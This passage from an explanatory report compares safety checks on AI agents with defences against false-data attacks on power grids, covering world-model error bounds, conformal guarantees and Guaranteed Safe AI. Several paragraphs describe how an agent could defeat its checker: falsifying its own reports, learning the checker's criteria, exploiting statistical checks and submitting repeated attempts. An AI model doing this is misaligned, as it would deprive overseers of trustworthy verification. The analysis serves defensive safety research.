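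Zhang and colleagues also warn against using the same model to train a system and to test it. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still pass the test. They recommend that someone other than the developer run the evaluation and choose its conditions. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* builds on the brief with questions that anyone deploying such a system should be able to answer, including where the model stops being reliable and who can halt the system.

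Zou (2026), at the University of York, explains in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* why accurate prediction is not enough. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how a car's safety changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor loses accuracy. Most world models also leave out the conditions under which a safety claim holds. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, from the same university, proposes a way to write these conditions so that software can check them.

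Engineers can already measure prediction error while a system is running. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use this measurement to make a robot's safety check more cautious when its model is doing badly. The model summarises each camera image as a list of numbers, z, and predicts the next list, ẑ. The error is the distance between them. From recent errors, the method calculates a radius q, up to a fixed maximum, and then judges the next action by the worst case within that radius:

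V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

V is the learned safety score, and a negative value means that the robot can't avoid failure. The check rarely interferes when predictions have been accurate, because q is small. Poor predictions increase q, which makes the robot switch to a safe action sooner.

Cao and Bansal tested this on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. The car hit an obstacle under earlier safety checks, including one based on how much several predictions differed. The predictions were similar even though they were all wrong. The new method detected the error and steered the car away from the obstacle.

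They also prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With one plausible choice of settings, the limit is 12 per cent, or 120 steps in a run of 1,000. It holds with high probability, but only if the run resembles those used for calibration. An agent that changed its behaviour to exploit the check might produce runs that do not. The theorem also does not restrict which steps these are, so they could include the most dangerous moments.

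*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) takes a similar statistical approach but covers whole sequences of steps. If the probability that a model's error exceeds its stated limit is at most 0.1 per cent at each step, the probability that this happens at least once in 50 steps is at most 5 per cent. A verifier can then check that the policy is safe for every state within those limits. This guarantee is weaker than full soundness, but it is measurable. It applies to a particular policy and to starting conditions like those in the calibration data, so a new policy needs a new calibration.

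### How closely AI agents resemble attackers on a grid

Grid models are based on well-established physics, although real blackouts have exposed errors in them. No comparable equations describe the settings where an AI agent trades, writes software or deals with the public, so a sound model is much harder to build. For an agent with a narrow physical task, such as the indoor robot, modeling is only slightly harder than for a grid.

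An agent's control over its own reports can also make checks on AI agents harder to defend than checks on a grid. On a grid, accurate meters may contradict the falsified ones, but an agent that describes its own work may be the only source of information about it, as if one party controlled all three meters in the three-meter example. An agent that can't alter any reports can benefit only from existing errors.

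Independent sensors can reverse this disadvantage when the agent works entirely on a computer. The operator can keep an exact record of every command and changed file where the agent can't reach it, usually for much less than it costs to secure meters across a grid. These records have no random noise that could hide a small change. The AI case is then easier to defend than the grid case. It is harder to defend when the possible harm is to people's beliefs or to a market, because no instrument measures that harm directly.

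In the Texas simulations, attacks failed when the attacker had the wrong model of the operator's dispatch program. An AI agent may learn much more about its checker, particularly if it trains against the checker or is told the reason for each rejection. Dalrymple and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to inspect safety specifications, which could let the agent see them too. This knowledge would make an imperfect checker harder to defend, but it would not weaken a sound one because the proof does not rely on secrecy.

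Repeated attempts also favour the agent, because even a checker that rarely makes mistakes is likely to let something harmful through eventually. A grid attacker who made 1,000 attempts would probably attract attention, whereas an agent may submit that many proposals in normal use. The operator can limit the number of attempts and investigate repeated rejections. The supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest a stricter rule for some tasks: the agent must prove that its answer is the only correct one. The agent can then choose only whether to answer, so it cannot pick a harmful answer from among many that would pass the check.

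Grids also have trained operators, who can make mistakes but whose judgement does not depend entirely on the checker's model. ARIA hopes to use AI in areas that now need human oversight at every step, and an AI agent may act too quickly for anyone to review each action. Without that review, the AI case is harder to defend. The N-1 rule also gives the grid a safety margin that can absorb the effects of undetected false data. An AI agent has no such margin unless its designers build one, for example by requiring that a backup controller can always recover.

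### AI on the grid itself

The two cases may eventually merge, because researchers are developing AI to help run power grids. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes an ARIA-funded project to develop AI agents that coordinate flexible electricity supply and demand. It reports that grid operators have not adopted the type of reinforcement learning the project studies because it lacks safety guarantees. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a controller under development in the United States that would steady the voltage by coordinating inverters already connected to the grid.

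*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Idaho National Laboratory runs a programme that helps the energy sector prepare for AI, and warns that AI may become unreliable if it receives bad data or if nobody checks its results. These projects mostly involve research, testing and support for human operators, and do not show that an AI agent already controls a large transmission grid without supervision.
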